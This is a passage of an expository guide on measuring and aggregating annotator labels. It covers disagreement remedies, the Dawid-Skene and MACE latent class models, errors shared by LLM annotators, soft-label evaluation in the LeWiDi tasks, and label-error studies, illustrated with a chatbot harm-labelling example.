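Annotators can also agree with one another more closely than with their own earlier scores. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts a second time. Their second scores correlated at 0.678 with each other, but at only 0.579 and 0.419 with their own first scores. They may have come to share an understanding of the task between rounds. If so, the first scores are less trustworthy, and the company, if it saw the same pattern, would do better to relabel the early replies than to average the two rounds.

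### Remedies

When the disputed replies share a feature that the instructions don't mention, the company should write a rule for it. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* gives the example of a ban on "offensive language" that leaves unclear whether quoting such language to teach about it is allowed. But it also warns that clarifying a policy can mean choosing between values. If a policy requires a chatbot to encourage freedom and equality, somebody has to decide whose understanding of freedom applies. When A and B disagree with C and D about medical advice, a new rule will produce agreement by overruling one side. The company may be right to do this, but it should know that it is setting policy.

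If annotators keep confusing two labels, one remedy is to merge them. Artstein advises rewriting the instructions and testing them again instead of merging the labels afterwards, because the available options affect people's choices. Another remedy is to split a broad question into narrower ones. In *Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020), one group of annotators answered yes or no to whether a comment met the definition in Malta's criminal code, and another answered a series of smaller questions. From the second group's answers, the researchers counted a comment as hate speech if it was negative, targeted a minority and contained a suggestion or threat. Fleiss' kappa was 0.69 with the smaller questions and 0.54 with the single one. Only 24 people took part, and some of the gain may have come from a change in what counted as hate speech.

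Training helps when annotators understand the question but not how to apply the rules. In *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), researchers recruited people who knew Myanmar's politics but not necessarily hate speech, and gave pairs of them the same posts. Average agreement rose from 68.75% to 93% by the fourth round. This is raw agreement on a rare label, so it can't show how much the annotators improved at recognising hate speech.

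Removing annotators is justified when there is separate evidence of carelessness, such as impossible speed or failure on planted items. Disagreement alone is a bad reason, because dropping dissenters raises measured agreement without improving any labels. In Artstein's example, alpha rises from 0.708 to 0.740 without annotator E, and to 0.801, just past the 0.80 threshold, if only A and C remain. The company should report how many people it removed, why, and what the coefficient was before.

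If annotators disagree but each gives stable, reasoned answers, there may be nothing to fix. In interviews, the psychiatrists described three approaches: putting safety first, keeping the patient engaged, and stressing culture. Their average rating is a compromise that none of them would necessarily defend. The company can adopt one approach as its policy, or keep and report the separate labels.

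### Agreement gained by narrowing the question

Most of these remedies raise kappa, and a team that watches only kappa may keep applying them until its labels no longer measure what it wanted to know. Suppose the 60 replies the two camps disagree on all give medical advice with a disclaimer. The company could rule that the disclaimer makes the advice harmless, that the advice is harmful despite the disclaimer, or that medical replies fall outside the study.

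| Rule | Replies counted | Fleiss' kappa | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice with a disclaimer is not harmful | 300 | 1 | 20% |
| Advice with a disclaimer is harmful | 300 | 1 | 40% |
| Leave these replies out | 240 | 1 | 25% |

Any of the three rules would produce perfect agreement if everyone followed it, but the harm rate under one is double the rate under another. Leaving the replies out also hides the type of reply the company knows least about.

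To guard against this, the company should write down what the harm rate is for before revising anything. After each revision, it can list the replies whose labels changed and ask somebody who didn't write the new rule whether the new labels still answer the original question. If a label stays unreliable, the company can publish it with a warning instead of redefining it. *CUA-SWE* did this with its stages of work, reporting them as exploratory and including the original agreement figures and the number of "unknown" labels.

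## Estimating hidden correct labels from the annotations alone

When annotators disagree about a reply, the company can take a majority vote, but that gives a careless annotator as much weight as a careful one. Weighting the votes by accuracy would require knowing how often each annotator is right, which the company can't check without the correct labels. Latent class models estimate the correct labels and the annotators' error rates together, using only the annotations. They assume that every item has one correct label that nobody has observed, so they don't suit matters of opinion.

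### The Dawid-Skene model

The best-known latent class model for labels comes from Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), which dealt with errors in patients' records. In the paper's example, five anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale.

The model has three parts. The first is the prevalence, the probability that a reply is truly harmful. The second is an error table for each annotator, which gives the probability that they choose each label, for each true label. With two labels, the table is determined by the annotator's sensitivity and specificity, the shares of harmful and harmless replies that they label correctly. The third is the assumption that annotators make errors independently once the true label is fixed. If a reply is harmful and B misses it, C is no more likely to miss it than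 any other harmful reply. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the model's key assumption and a simplification of reality, though a very useful one.

The company doesn't know the true labels, the prevalence or the error tables. A procedure called expectation-maximisation starts from rough guesses, such as majority votes, and repeats two steps.

The expectation step calculates how likely each reply is to be harmful, given the current estimates. Suppose they put the prevalence at 10%. A has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.99, while B and C both have 0.60 and 0.80. A marks a reply harmful, and B and C mark it not harmful. The reply could have received these labels in two ways:

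- it is harmful, A caught it, and B and C missed it: 0.10 × 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.0152
- it is harmless, A raised a false alarm, and B and C were right: 0.90 × 0.01 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.00576

The reply is probably harmful, with an estimated probability of 0.73, even though the majority called it harmless. A's label multiplies the odds of harm by 95 (0.95/0.01) because A rarely labels a harmless reply harmful. B's and C's labels each only halve the odds (0.40/0.80) because both often miss harmful replies. The result depends heavily on the estimates. If A's specificity were 0.95, the probability of harm would be 0.35, and if instead the prevalence were 1%, it would be 0.19.

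The maximisation step then updates the prevalence and the error tables, counting each reply in proportion to its probability. The reply above counts as 0.73 of a harmful reply and 0.27 of a harmless one. Suppose the probabilities of being harmful add up to 12 across 100 replies, and to 10.8 across the replies A marked harmful. The new prevalence is 12%, and A's new sensitivity is 10.8/12, or 0.90. The two steps alternate until the estimates stop changing. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure", but it can stop at a solution that is better than similar ones without being the best overall, so researchers often run it from several starting points.

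Rare labels cause a further problem. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, point out that expectation-maximisation often produces error probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. If the data contain only three harmful replies and B labels all of them harmful, B's estimated sensitivity is 1. The model then gives any reply that B marks "not harmful" zero probability of being harmful, however the other annotators label it. Pullin and colleagues' software avoids this by adding a prior, an assumption about the annotators that has roughly the same effect as eight extra labels, 60% of them correct. With that prior, B's estimated sensitivity would be about (3 + 4.8) / (3 + 8), or 0.71.

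### How many annotators the model needs

Two annotators are too few to estimate the hidden correct labels from the annotations alone. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, compare the number of unknowns with the number of independent facts in the data. When there are two possible labels, the unknowns are the prevalence and two error rates for each annotator, and the facts are the shares of items with each pattern of labels. With two annotators, there are five unknowns but only three independent facts, because there are four patterns and their shares must add up to 100%. With three annotators, there are eight patterns, which give seven independent facts for seven unknowns.

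| Annotators | Independent facts | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 |

The company can see the problem in the first table of A's and B's labels, where both marked 20 of 100 replies harmful, A alone marked 10 and B alone marked 20. At least four accounts of these labels fit the counts exactly:

| Assumption | Harm rate | A's sensitivity and specificity | B's sensitivity and specificity |
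|---|---|---|---|
| A is always right | 30% | 1, 1 | 0.67, 0.71 |
| B is always right | 40% | 0.50, 0.83 | 1, 1 |
| Nobody raises a false alarm | 60% | 0.50, 1 | 0.67, 1 |
| Nobody misses a harmful reply | 16% | 1, 0.83 | 1, 0.71 |

The labels provide no reason to prefer 60% to 16%, so the company needs other information or assumptions. Walter and Irwig describe studies that treat the accuracy of one doctor or test as already known, and others, such as a comparison of mammography with physical examination, that assume no false alarms. They warn that treating an imperfect annotator as perfect makes the other annotator look less accurate than they are.

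Another solution is to have the same two annotators label items from two sources with different prevalence, such as replies about medicine and replies about cooking. This gives six facts and six unknowns if the annotators' error rates are the same for both sources, which is doubtful for replies as different as these.

*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used a Dawid-Skene model with only two annotators, both language models. It started the estimation from 400 human labels and added priors that favoured accurate annotators. The two language models' labels alone could not have determined the error tables, so the quality of the result depends on the human labels and priors.

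With three annotators, the estimates come from comparing pairs of annotators. Walter and Irwig analyse the judgments of three experienced readers who examined chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the lining around the lungs.

| Readers | Men both marked positive | Expected by chance | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 53 | 4.4 | 48.6 |
| 1 and 2 | 46 | 6.0 | 40.0 |
| 2 and 3 | 45 | 5.8 | 39.2 |

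If errors are independent, each excess is proportional to the product of the two readers' skills, where skill is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The ratio of two readers' excesses with a third reader is therefore the ratio of their skills. Reader 1's excess with reader 3 is 48.6 and reader 2's is 39.2, so reader 1 is 1.24 times as skilled as reader 2. The full model gives the same ratio.

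Here are the error rates, first scored against the majority of the three readers and then estimated by the model:

| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of positives missed, against the majority | 0.145 | 0.250 | 0.158 |
| Share of positives missed, by the model | 0.235 | 0.356 | 0.251 |
| False alarm rate, by the model | 0.011 | 0.035 | 0.010 |

Scoring against the majority makes the readers look better because each reader helps decide the majority label. The model also raises the estimated prevalence from 4.5% to 5.4%, although the most probable label under the model is the majority label for every man. The extra cases come from the 103 men whom only one reader marked positive. Each of these men probably doesn't have the condition, but about 15 of the 103 probably do. The company's harm rate could likewise change even when no individual label does. However, the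 standard error of the prevalence is 2.3 percentage points, so these data don't show clearly which estimate is closer to the true prevalence.

With four annotators, the data provide six more independent values than the model needs to estimate its parameters, so its fit can be tested. With three, the model usually reproduces the data exactly whether or not its assumptions are true. Walter and Irwig add that the test of fit may have little power, and that a poor fit doesn't show which assumption has failed.

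Even with many annotators, the annotations alone don't determine which hidden category is which. If the data fit a model in which 10% of items are harmful and annotators are nearly always right, they fit equally well a model in which 90% are harmful and annotators are nearly always wrong. Researchers rule out the second model by assuming that annotators are generally better than chance.

### Comparisons with agreement coefficients and majority vote

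Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) argue in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that high agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for good labels. They compared the usual checks on trained annotators with a model applied to crowd workers' word-sense labels. The model measured the certainty of each label, while kappa gives one figure for the whole set. The crowd labels also cost less than half as much as the trained annotators' labels.

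High agreement isn't necessary for inferring the correct labels. Suppose half of the replies are harmful and nine annotators each label 75% of them correctly, making independent errors. Kappa between any two annotators is only 0.25, but the majority label is correct for 95% of replies. Artstein similarly notes that unreliable labels sometimes contain enough information to infer the correct ones, though this requires labels from several annotators.

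*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) introduced a simpler model for crowd workers, some of whom answer carelessly just to get paid. The model assumes that an annotator either gives the correct label for an item or ignores the item and picks a label according to a fixed habit, such as always choosing the first option. MACE measures each annotator's trustworthiness by estimating how often they do not fall back on the habit. With five possible labels, it needs five numbers per annotator, compared with 20 for a full error table, but with two labels both models need two.

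Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three sets of crowd labels for which expert labels were available. Annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another in the first set, the order of events in the second, and the sense of a word in the third. The table gives the correlations between annotators' actual accuracy and several estimates of it.

| Estimate of an annotator's quality | Inference | Order of events | Word senses |
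|---|---|---|---|
| Average raw agreement with others | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Average Cohen's kappa with others | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| MACE without a prior | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| MACE with a prior | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Kappa was a poor guide on the word-sense task because nearly all the annotators chose the same few labels and nearly all were right. MACE also did poorly on this task until the researchers added a prior that assumed most annotators either try or don't care.

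MACE improved the labels themselves much less. Its accuracy was 0.93 for inference, 0.94 for the order of events and 0.99 for word senses, compared with 0.90, 0.93 and 0.99 for majority vote. The gain on the 800 inference items is about 24 labels. Two models more complicated than MACE did no better. Using MACE's certainty estimates to leave out the least certain 10% of items helped more, raising accuracy to 0.95 for inference and 0.97 for the order of events.

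The advantage was larger in simulations with many careless annotators. Hovy and colleagues mixed annotators who were right 95% of the time with others who chose at random or always picked the first label. MACE needed fewer good annotators than majority vote to recover the correct labels. But the simulated careless annotators behaved just as MACE models them.

MACE also assumes that, before seeing the data, all labels are equally likely to be correct, which is unsuitable when harm is rare. In the earlier example, changing the prevalence from 10% to 50% raises the probability that the disputed reply is harmful from 0.73 to 0.96.

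Later work has not settled on one method. Pullin and colleagues cite Paun and colleagues (2018), who found that a version of the Dawid-Skene model that pools information across annotators generally predicted better than the original. Gao and Zhou's *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) notes that majority vote is robust to wrong model assumptions, while the Dawid-Skene model is sensitive to them. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains that choosing the most probable label is the best possible rule if the prevalence and error tables are known, but in practice a team has to estimate them.

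The chatbot company could sensibly run the model alongside the majority vote and read the replies on which the two differ. There will be few such replies if the company has only a few, similarly skilled annotators. The model is more likely to be worth the trouble with dozens of crowd workers of very uneven quality, since it may then differ from the majority vote on many replies.

### Mistakes that annotators share

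The Dawid-Skene model assumes independent errors, but clinicians with similar training tend to misjudge the same patients, as Walter and Irwig point out. These shared errors raise agreement above what independent errors would produce, so the model overestimates the clinicians' accuracy.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies are harmful. All three annotators flag 50 of them, but only C flags the other 50, which contain bad medical advice that A and B don't recognise. No annotator flags a harmless reply.

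| | Actual value | Dawid-Skene estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | 10% | 5% |
| A's and B's sensitivity | 0.50 | 1 |
| C's sensitivity | 1 | 1 |
| C's specificity | 1 | 0.95 |

The estimates reproduce the data perfectly. Because A and B always match, the model can only treat their labels as the truth, so it estimates that C, the best annotator, is the only one who makes mistakes. A company that used these estimates to decide whom to keep would drop C. The same thing may have happened to reader 2 of the X-rays. Walter and Irwig note that their results are also consistent with readers 1 and 3 making correlated errors, or with reader 2 using different criteria.

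Shared errors also make the probabilities for individual replies too extreme. Suppose three AI judges each have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, and the prevalence is 10%. If all three mark a reply harmful, the model puts the probability of harm at 98%. But if the judges always give the same label, the second and third add no evidence, and the correct probability is 47%. This is a practical concern because Kim and colleagues found that language models often choose the same wrong answer.

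Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, measured the mistakes that language models share when reading company filings. Four models read excerpts from 15,600 annual reports by US companies and flagged reports that stated a numerical debt covenant, a limit in a loan agreement such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. All four had the same excerpts, prompt and rules for processing their answers. Gun then changed one of the shared rules so that covenants in attached loan contracts counted, as well as those in the report itself.

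| | Report only | Report and contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Reports flagged by each language model | 20.0–22.2% | 22.8–24.8% |
| Reports on which two models disagreed | 5.3–6.2% | 5.4–6.2% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.822 | 0.834 |
| AC1 | 0.912 | 0.906 |
| Prevalence estimated by Dawid-Skene | about 22% | about 25% |

The choice of rule changed the results a researcher would publish. Disclosed covenants rose by about 13 percentage points between 2000–2006 and 2020–2025 under the first rule and by less than eight under the second. But the models agreed about equally often under both rules, and kappa and AC1 moved in opposite directions.

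The Dawid-Skene model estimated a sensitivity of 0.87 to 0.93 and a specificity of 0.98 to 0.99 for the four language models under both rules. When all four found no covenant, it estimated a probability below 0.0001 that there was one. The Dawid-Skene model fit the data badly, because every pair of language models flagged the same reports more often than they would if their errors were independent. The poor fit suggests that the language models share errors, but it doesn't measure how often.

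Gun had two stronger language models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, read 420 of the filings in full. They found a covenant in 16 of the 220 sampled filings that all four original models had labeled "no covenant". After weighting the sample and adding other known misses, Gun estimated that about 5% of the unanimous "no covenant" filings stated one, or about 1% if only the plainest type of covenant counts. Even 1% is over a hundred times the probability that the Dawid-Skene model implied. All four models had missed about one in eight of the filings with a covenant.

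All 16 misses came from the shared rules. Five covenants were outside the excerpts. Eight were of a kind that Gun's definition included but the prompt left out. Two had formulas as thresholds, which a rule excluded because they weren't single numbers. The last covenant ran across a page break, so the models' quotations of it failed a check against the text.

Gun shows that the problem is arithmetic and doesn't depend on these particular filings. Each model's yes-or-no answer is the correct answer, possibly reversed by an error all the models share and possibly reversed again by an error specific to that model. Comparing two models' answers cancels out both the correct answer and the shared error. A filing with a covenant that every model missed therefore produces the same four outputs as a filing without one, and no calculation on the outputs can tell the two apart.

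The 5% figure is itself somewhat uncertain, because the two readers were also language models and may share mistakes. Gun labelled 30 settled clauses without seeing the readers' answers, and agreed with them on 24, disagreed on two and was undecided on four. But the readers read whole filings instead of excerpts, so they couldn't repeat the mistakes caused by the selection rules.

### Information from outside the labels

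Many teams accept unanimous labels and review only the disputed ones. In Gun's data, this would have accepted about 89% of the filings without review, including all of the shared misses. Gun recommends also reading a random sample of the unanimous items. If 5% of the chatbot's unanimously "harmless" replies were in fact harmful, reading 60 of them would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. Whoever reads the sample should have information the annotators lacked, such as the whole conversation or a pharmacist's knowledge, or they may repeat the mistake.

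A team can also give the model some items with known labels. Hovy and colleagues found that MACE became more accurate when they supplied the correct labels for some items, and that it made better use of those labels than majority vote did. Known items can help with mistakes that annotators share only if they include the kind of reply the annotators get wrong.

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) propose the "surprisingly popular" rule. People answer a question and predict how others will answer it, and the rule selects the answer that is more common than they predicted. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people in their study wrongly said yes and expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who correctly said no expected to be in the minority. "No" therefore got more votes than predicted, and the rule selected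 it. Similarly, if 60% of a panel called a reply about drug interactions harmless but the panel had predicted 85% on average, the rule would label the reply harmful. Across 490 items, including state capitals, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. It made 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted fairly even splits. Unlike a latent class model, it works on a single question, so it doesn't need a record of each annotator's labels. It can't help if nobody on the panel recognises the harm, or if the available evidence is misleading.

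### Differences of view counted as errors

Latent class models assume one correct label per item, so they cannot represent two defensible answers. They count every departure from the estimated label as an annotator's error. Pullin and colleagues acknowledge this limit by describing their aim as estimating the true class "to the extent that this is meaningful and well-defined".

In the two-camp version of the study in the previous section, A and B marked 60 replies harmful that C and D did not, while all four marked another 60 harmful and 180 harmless. Under the best-fitting Dawid-Skene model, A and B have perfect error tables, C and D have a sensitivity of 0.50, and the 60 disputed replies have a probability of harm of 1.

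This result comes from the sizes of the two undisputed groups, not from the content of the replies. The model fits best when the disputed replies join the smaller group, because explaining the labels then requires fewer coincidences. Had the panel agreed that 180 replies were harmful and 60 harmless, the same calculation would have rated C and D as perfect annotators and the disputed replies as certainly harmless, even though the merits of each view about medical advice would be the same.

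The company would have some warning here, because four annotators are enough to test the model's fit. The model predicts that C and D will disagree on about 60 replies, but they never disagree. With only A, B and C, the company would have no such warning, and the model would estimate that C misses half of the harm.

The checks for camps among the annotators therefore have to come before fitting the Dawid-Skene model, which is suitable when most disagreements are mistakes that the annotators would agree to correct.

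## Keeping the spread of labels instead of one answer

Latent class models don't suit a question like whether a joke is harmful, because ten careful people may split six to four without any of them being mistaken. For such questions, the chatbot company can record the split instead of looking for a correct label. The reference for the joke becomes a label distribution, 60% "harmful" and 40% "not harmful". Researchers also call this a soft label, as opposed to a single hard label.

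### Variation as information

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argued early for keeping the spread of labels. They showed crowd workers medical sentences and asked which relation each sentence expressed between two marked terms, such as a drug and a disease. For one sentence, all 13 votes went to "symptom". For another, five went to "cause", three to "symptom" and three to "manifestation", and the other five were scattered. A majority label would record "symptom" for the first and "cause" for the second, hiding how much less the workers agreed on the second. Aroyo and Welty take scattered votes as a sign that the sentence is vague, that the categories don't suit it or that a worker is careless. They suggest giving clear sentences more weight when training or testing a system.

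They also distrust detailed instructions as a way to reduce disagreement. One set of guidelines told annotators to treat geographic relations as static, so a sentence about Monica Lewinsky going somewhere else to escape the chaos in the nation's capital counted as placing her in the capital. Annotators who followed this rule would agree with one another, but most readers would think their label was wrong.

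Aroyo and Welty go too far when they claim that, outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative and closely tied to consensus. Most people in Prelec and colleagues' study thought that Philadelphia was the capital of Pennsylvania, and the share who thought so reflects a common mistake, not a range of reasonable views.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, takes a narrower position. Plank accepts that a single reference label makes sense for a question like "What is the capital of Italy?", and reserves the term "human label variation" for plausible differences. The term excludes errors, such as slips of attention. The word "disagreement" suggests that two views can't both hold, when often they can. Plank asks teams to release every annotator's labels, even if only for part of the data, and to test systems against them. At the time, most papers proposing ways to learn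 from variation still scored their systems against one label per item. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed annotation research from 2020 to 2025 and argue that usual practice still treats disagreement as technical noise.

### Scoring a prediction against a distribution

Suppose one system puts the probability that the joke is harmful at 0.60 and another puts it at 0.95. Both match the majority, so accuracy can't separate them. Log loss, also called cross-entropy, can. For each annotator, it takes the probability that the system gave to the label the annotator chose, and charges minus the natural logarithm of that probability. If p is the system's probability of "harmful", the average over the panel is:

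log loss = −(0.60 × ln p + 0.40 × ln(1 − p))

| System's answer | Log loss against the majority label | Log loss against the 60–40 split | Manhattan distance from the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.23 | 0.70 |

The second system gave a probability of only 0.05 to the label that four in ten people chose, so its loss on each of those people's labels is about 3.0. When the systems are scored against the majority label alone, the order reverses and the overconfident second system looks far better.

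The lowest possible log loss is 0.67 on this reply and 0 on a unanimous one, so average log loss depends partly on how contested the replies are. Subtracting the minimum makes the figures easier to compare and gives 0 for the first system and 0.56 for the second.

The last column shows a simpler measure, Manhattan distance, which is the sum over all labels of the gap between the predicted share and the panel's share. For the second system it is |0.95 − 0.60| + |0.05 − 0.40|, or 0.70. The distance ranges from 0 for a perfect prediction to 2 for the worst possible one.

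Ordered ratings need a measure that also counts how far apart the labels are. The Wasserstein distance multiplies each misplaced share by the number of steps it must move along the scale. Suppose half of a panel rates a reply's harm 1 and the other half rates it 2. A system that predicts half 1 and half 3 puts half of the votes one step too high, so its distance is 0.5. If it predicts half 1 and half 5, its distance is 1.5. The Manhattan distance is 1 in both cases.

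### The Learning with Disagreements tasks

Researchers compare systems of this kind in the Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi) shared tasks, competitions in which every team trains on the same data and predicts labels for the same unseen items. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which followed those of 2021 and 2023 and received predictions from 15 teams. Earlier editions scored predictions with log loss, but the organisers replaced it with the Manhattan and Wasserstein distances after research found that log loss had counterintuitive properties.

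Teams could predict the label distribution for each item, the label each annotator gave, or both. The table compares the best team on each dataset with a baseline that always predicts the most common label in the training data. Lower scores are better.

| What annotators judged | Items | Annotators in all | Distance from the distribution (best / baseline) | Error on individual labels (best / baseline) |
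|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, from 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 872 | 0.746 / 1.170 | 0.156 / 0.239 |
| Irony in nine languages, yes or no | 18,778 | 506 | 0.422 / 0.518 | 0.289 / 0.316 |
| Whether two questions mean the same, from −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 | 0.983 / 3.231 | 0.080 / 0.362 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another, three labels | 500 | 4 | 0.233 / 0.595 | 0.124 / 0.345 |

The table gives Wasserstein distances for the two rating scales and Manhattan distances for the others, so its rows can't be compared with one another. With two labels, the Manhattan distance is twice the error in either label's predicted share, so on irony the best team's predicted share of "ironic" votes was off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the baseline.

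Individual labels were even harder to predict on that dataset. The best team got 28.9% of them wrong and the baseline 31.6%, and no other team did significantly better than the baseline. Leonardelli and colleagues suspect the large number of annotators was the reason.

The gains were much larger on the two small datasets, where the same four people labelled everything and explained each label in writing. The leading systems used those explanations. The chatbot company would have such explanations only for replies its annotators had already labelled.

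The top three teams overall all predicted each annotator's label first and then combined the predictions into a distribution. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes one of these systems, which showed a language model ten of an annotator's earlier labels before asking it for the next. The winning team found that such examples helped a great deal, while age, gender and similar details hardly helped. However, another team's smaller model improved when it was given annotators' nationality and ethnicity. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well these systems would predict the labels of new annotators.

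The NLPerspectives workshop, which hosted the 2025 edition, met again in May 2026, but its *Programme* lists no shared task. The nearest 2026 equivalent is EXIST, a separate series on detecting sexism in social media, which used 8,294 memes and short videos in English and Spanish. The 122 teams submitted 1,306 sets of predictions. The organisers compared the 523 sets that gave probabilities with the shares of annotators who chose each label. For the other 783, they reduced the annotators' votes to single labels. They counted a meme as sexist or not sexist only if more than three annotators chose that answer, so the single-label scores leave out the most evenly contested memes.

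### Predicting particular people

The distribution for the joke shows how many people object to it, but not who they are. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built a system that predicts how each annotator in a dataset would label a new comment. The user then chooses the make-up of a jury, for example six men and six women, split evenly between four racial groups. The system draws annotators to match, predicts each one's vote and combines the votes. It repeats this with other juries of the same make-up to show how often they would reach a different verdict, and can find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

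In an experiment, 18 moderators of online communities chose juries to decide whether comments were toxic. Compared with the panel behind a large toxicity dataset, their juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. The new juries changed 14% of the classifications, so the choice of jury affects the outcome, but there is no correct label to check whether the new outcomes were better. The system predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62 points, against 1.05 for a standard model trained on pooled labels. Its average error on the pooled labels was also lower, at 0.27 against 0.41.

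Models of individual annotators do worst with dissenters, who are the main reason for building them. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets. For each standard deviation increase in an annotator's disagreement with the others, the squared error of the predictions for that annotator rose by about 2.5% of its maximum. The number of labels an annotator had supplied made no significant difference. Some of the effect is probably noise, since people who click at random also disagree with the others, and their clicks can't be predicted. Still, the company can't rely on a simulated dissenter to vote as the real one would.

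Training a model on distributions can also involve a trade-off. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, found that models trained this way matched the annotators better on contested comments but worse on unanimous ones. They also marked more comments as contested than the annotators did. Asking language models to imitate particular annotators did not help, though each model was given only a few labels from the annotator it was imitating.

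### How many annotators a distribution needs

A panel's split is an estimate of how a larger group would split. The standard error of a share s from n annotators is √(s(1 − s)/n). For ten annotators who split six to four, that is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10), or about 0.15. An approximate 95% interval runs from 0.30 to 0.90, so ten annotators are too few to tell which label most people would choose, let alone whether the share is nearer 0.5 or 0.7.

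| Annotators per reply | Standard error of a 60% share |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.05 |

Halving the sampling error in the estimated share of each label takes four times as many annotators per item. ChaosNLI, a dataset of judgments about whether one sentence follows from another, has 100 labels for each of about 3,000 items, or roughly 300,000 in total.

Aroyo and Welty report that the spread of votes settles at about 15 workers per sentence, but their evidence is a chart that adds up the votes for 30 sentences. With 20 workers per sentence, the chart combines 600 sets of answers. For a single sentence, a 60% share from 15 workers still has a standard error of 13 percentage points.

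The small size of panels matters less when the company scores a system over thousands of replies, provided it uses log loss. The panels' sampling errors then cancel out, and the average comes close to what very large panels would give. Manhattan distance lacks this property. Suppose 90% of people would call a reply harmful, and panels of five label it. A system that answers 0.90 has an expected distance of 0.24, while one that answers 1 has an expected distance of 0.20, so the worse forecast scores better. This happens because 59% of such panels are unanimous that the reply is harmful. Under log loss, the loss for an answer of 1 would be infinite if even one annotator dissented.

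The irony data have about five labels per item, so no system could have brought the distance close to zero. For an item that 60% of people would call ironic, even a forecast of exactly 60% has an expected distance of 0.33 from the labels of five annotators.

### Mistakes among the labels

A distribution of labels keeps careless labels along with considered ones. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and said whether the first made the second true, false or neither. They could choose more than one label, and explained each in a sentence. At least a month later, the same four read all 1,933 explanations, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still thought their own explanation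 made sense.

| Labels kept | Distinct labels on the 500 items | Labels per item | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Those that an annotator who gave them still accepted | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Those that at least two of the other three accepted | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

The annotators themselves later judged about 15% of the distinct labels to be errors. Removing these left an average of 1.50 labels per item, so much of the variation did not come from carelessness. We can conclude little from the rise in alpha, because the procedure removes labels that people disagree about. The items came from a collection that earlier annotators had disagreed on, so the share of errors may differ in other datasets.

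The two ways of checking can also conflict. In one pair of sentences, the first says that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator labeled the pair a contradiction and later rejected their own explanation for that label, but two of the other three annotators accepted it. By then the annotators had read one another's explanations, so some may have been persuaded by those rather than noticing a mistake of their own.

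Chew and colleagues used the second round to test whether the labels reflect one shared truth or several individual ones. If there is one truth, whether a judge accepts a label should depend mostly on the item, because hard items confuse everybody, but if there are several, it should depend more on who is judging and whose label it is. In their model, the variance was 0.94 between items, 1.16 between judges and 0.23 between particular pairs of labeller and judge. They conclude that individual truths describe the data better. The figures support this only weakly, because items mattered nearly as much as judges, there were only four judges, and some may have been more lenient than others. Chew and colleagues also warn that two people may agree because they share a shortcut or had the same training.

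Their other result is more persuasive. Labels on ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of departing from the consensus, but annotators had about a third lower odds of later rejecting their own labels on these items. Annotators mostly stood by their minority readings. The ninefold figure is partly circular, because the researchers used the pattern of labels to identify ambiguous items.

Repeat labels strengthen the objection. In Abercrombie and colleagues' study, crowd workers contradicted about a quarter of their own labels after two weeks and disagreed with one another 33.3% of the time. Inconsistency alone could therefore account for about three-quarters of their disagreement. Some of that inconsistency may come from ambiguous items rather than careless work, since the researchers chose items that earlier annotators had disputed.

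Two researchers then tried to classify the same items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their agreement coefficients ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 across the four tasks, and their categories did not explain which items had inconsistent labels. The company can get a rough error rate by asking annotators to explain and recheck a sample of their labels, but it is unlikely to be able to sort every dissenting label into error or opinion.

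### Who was on the panel

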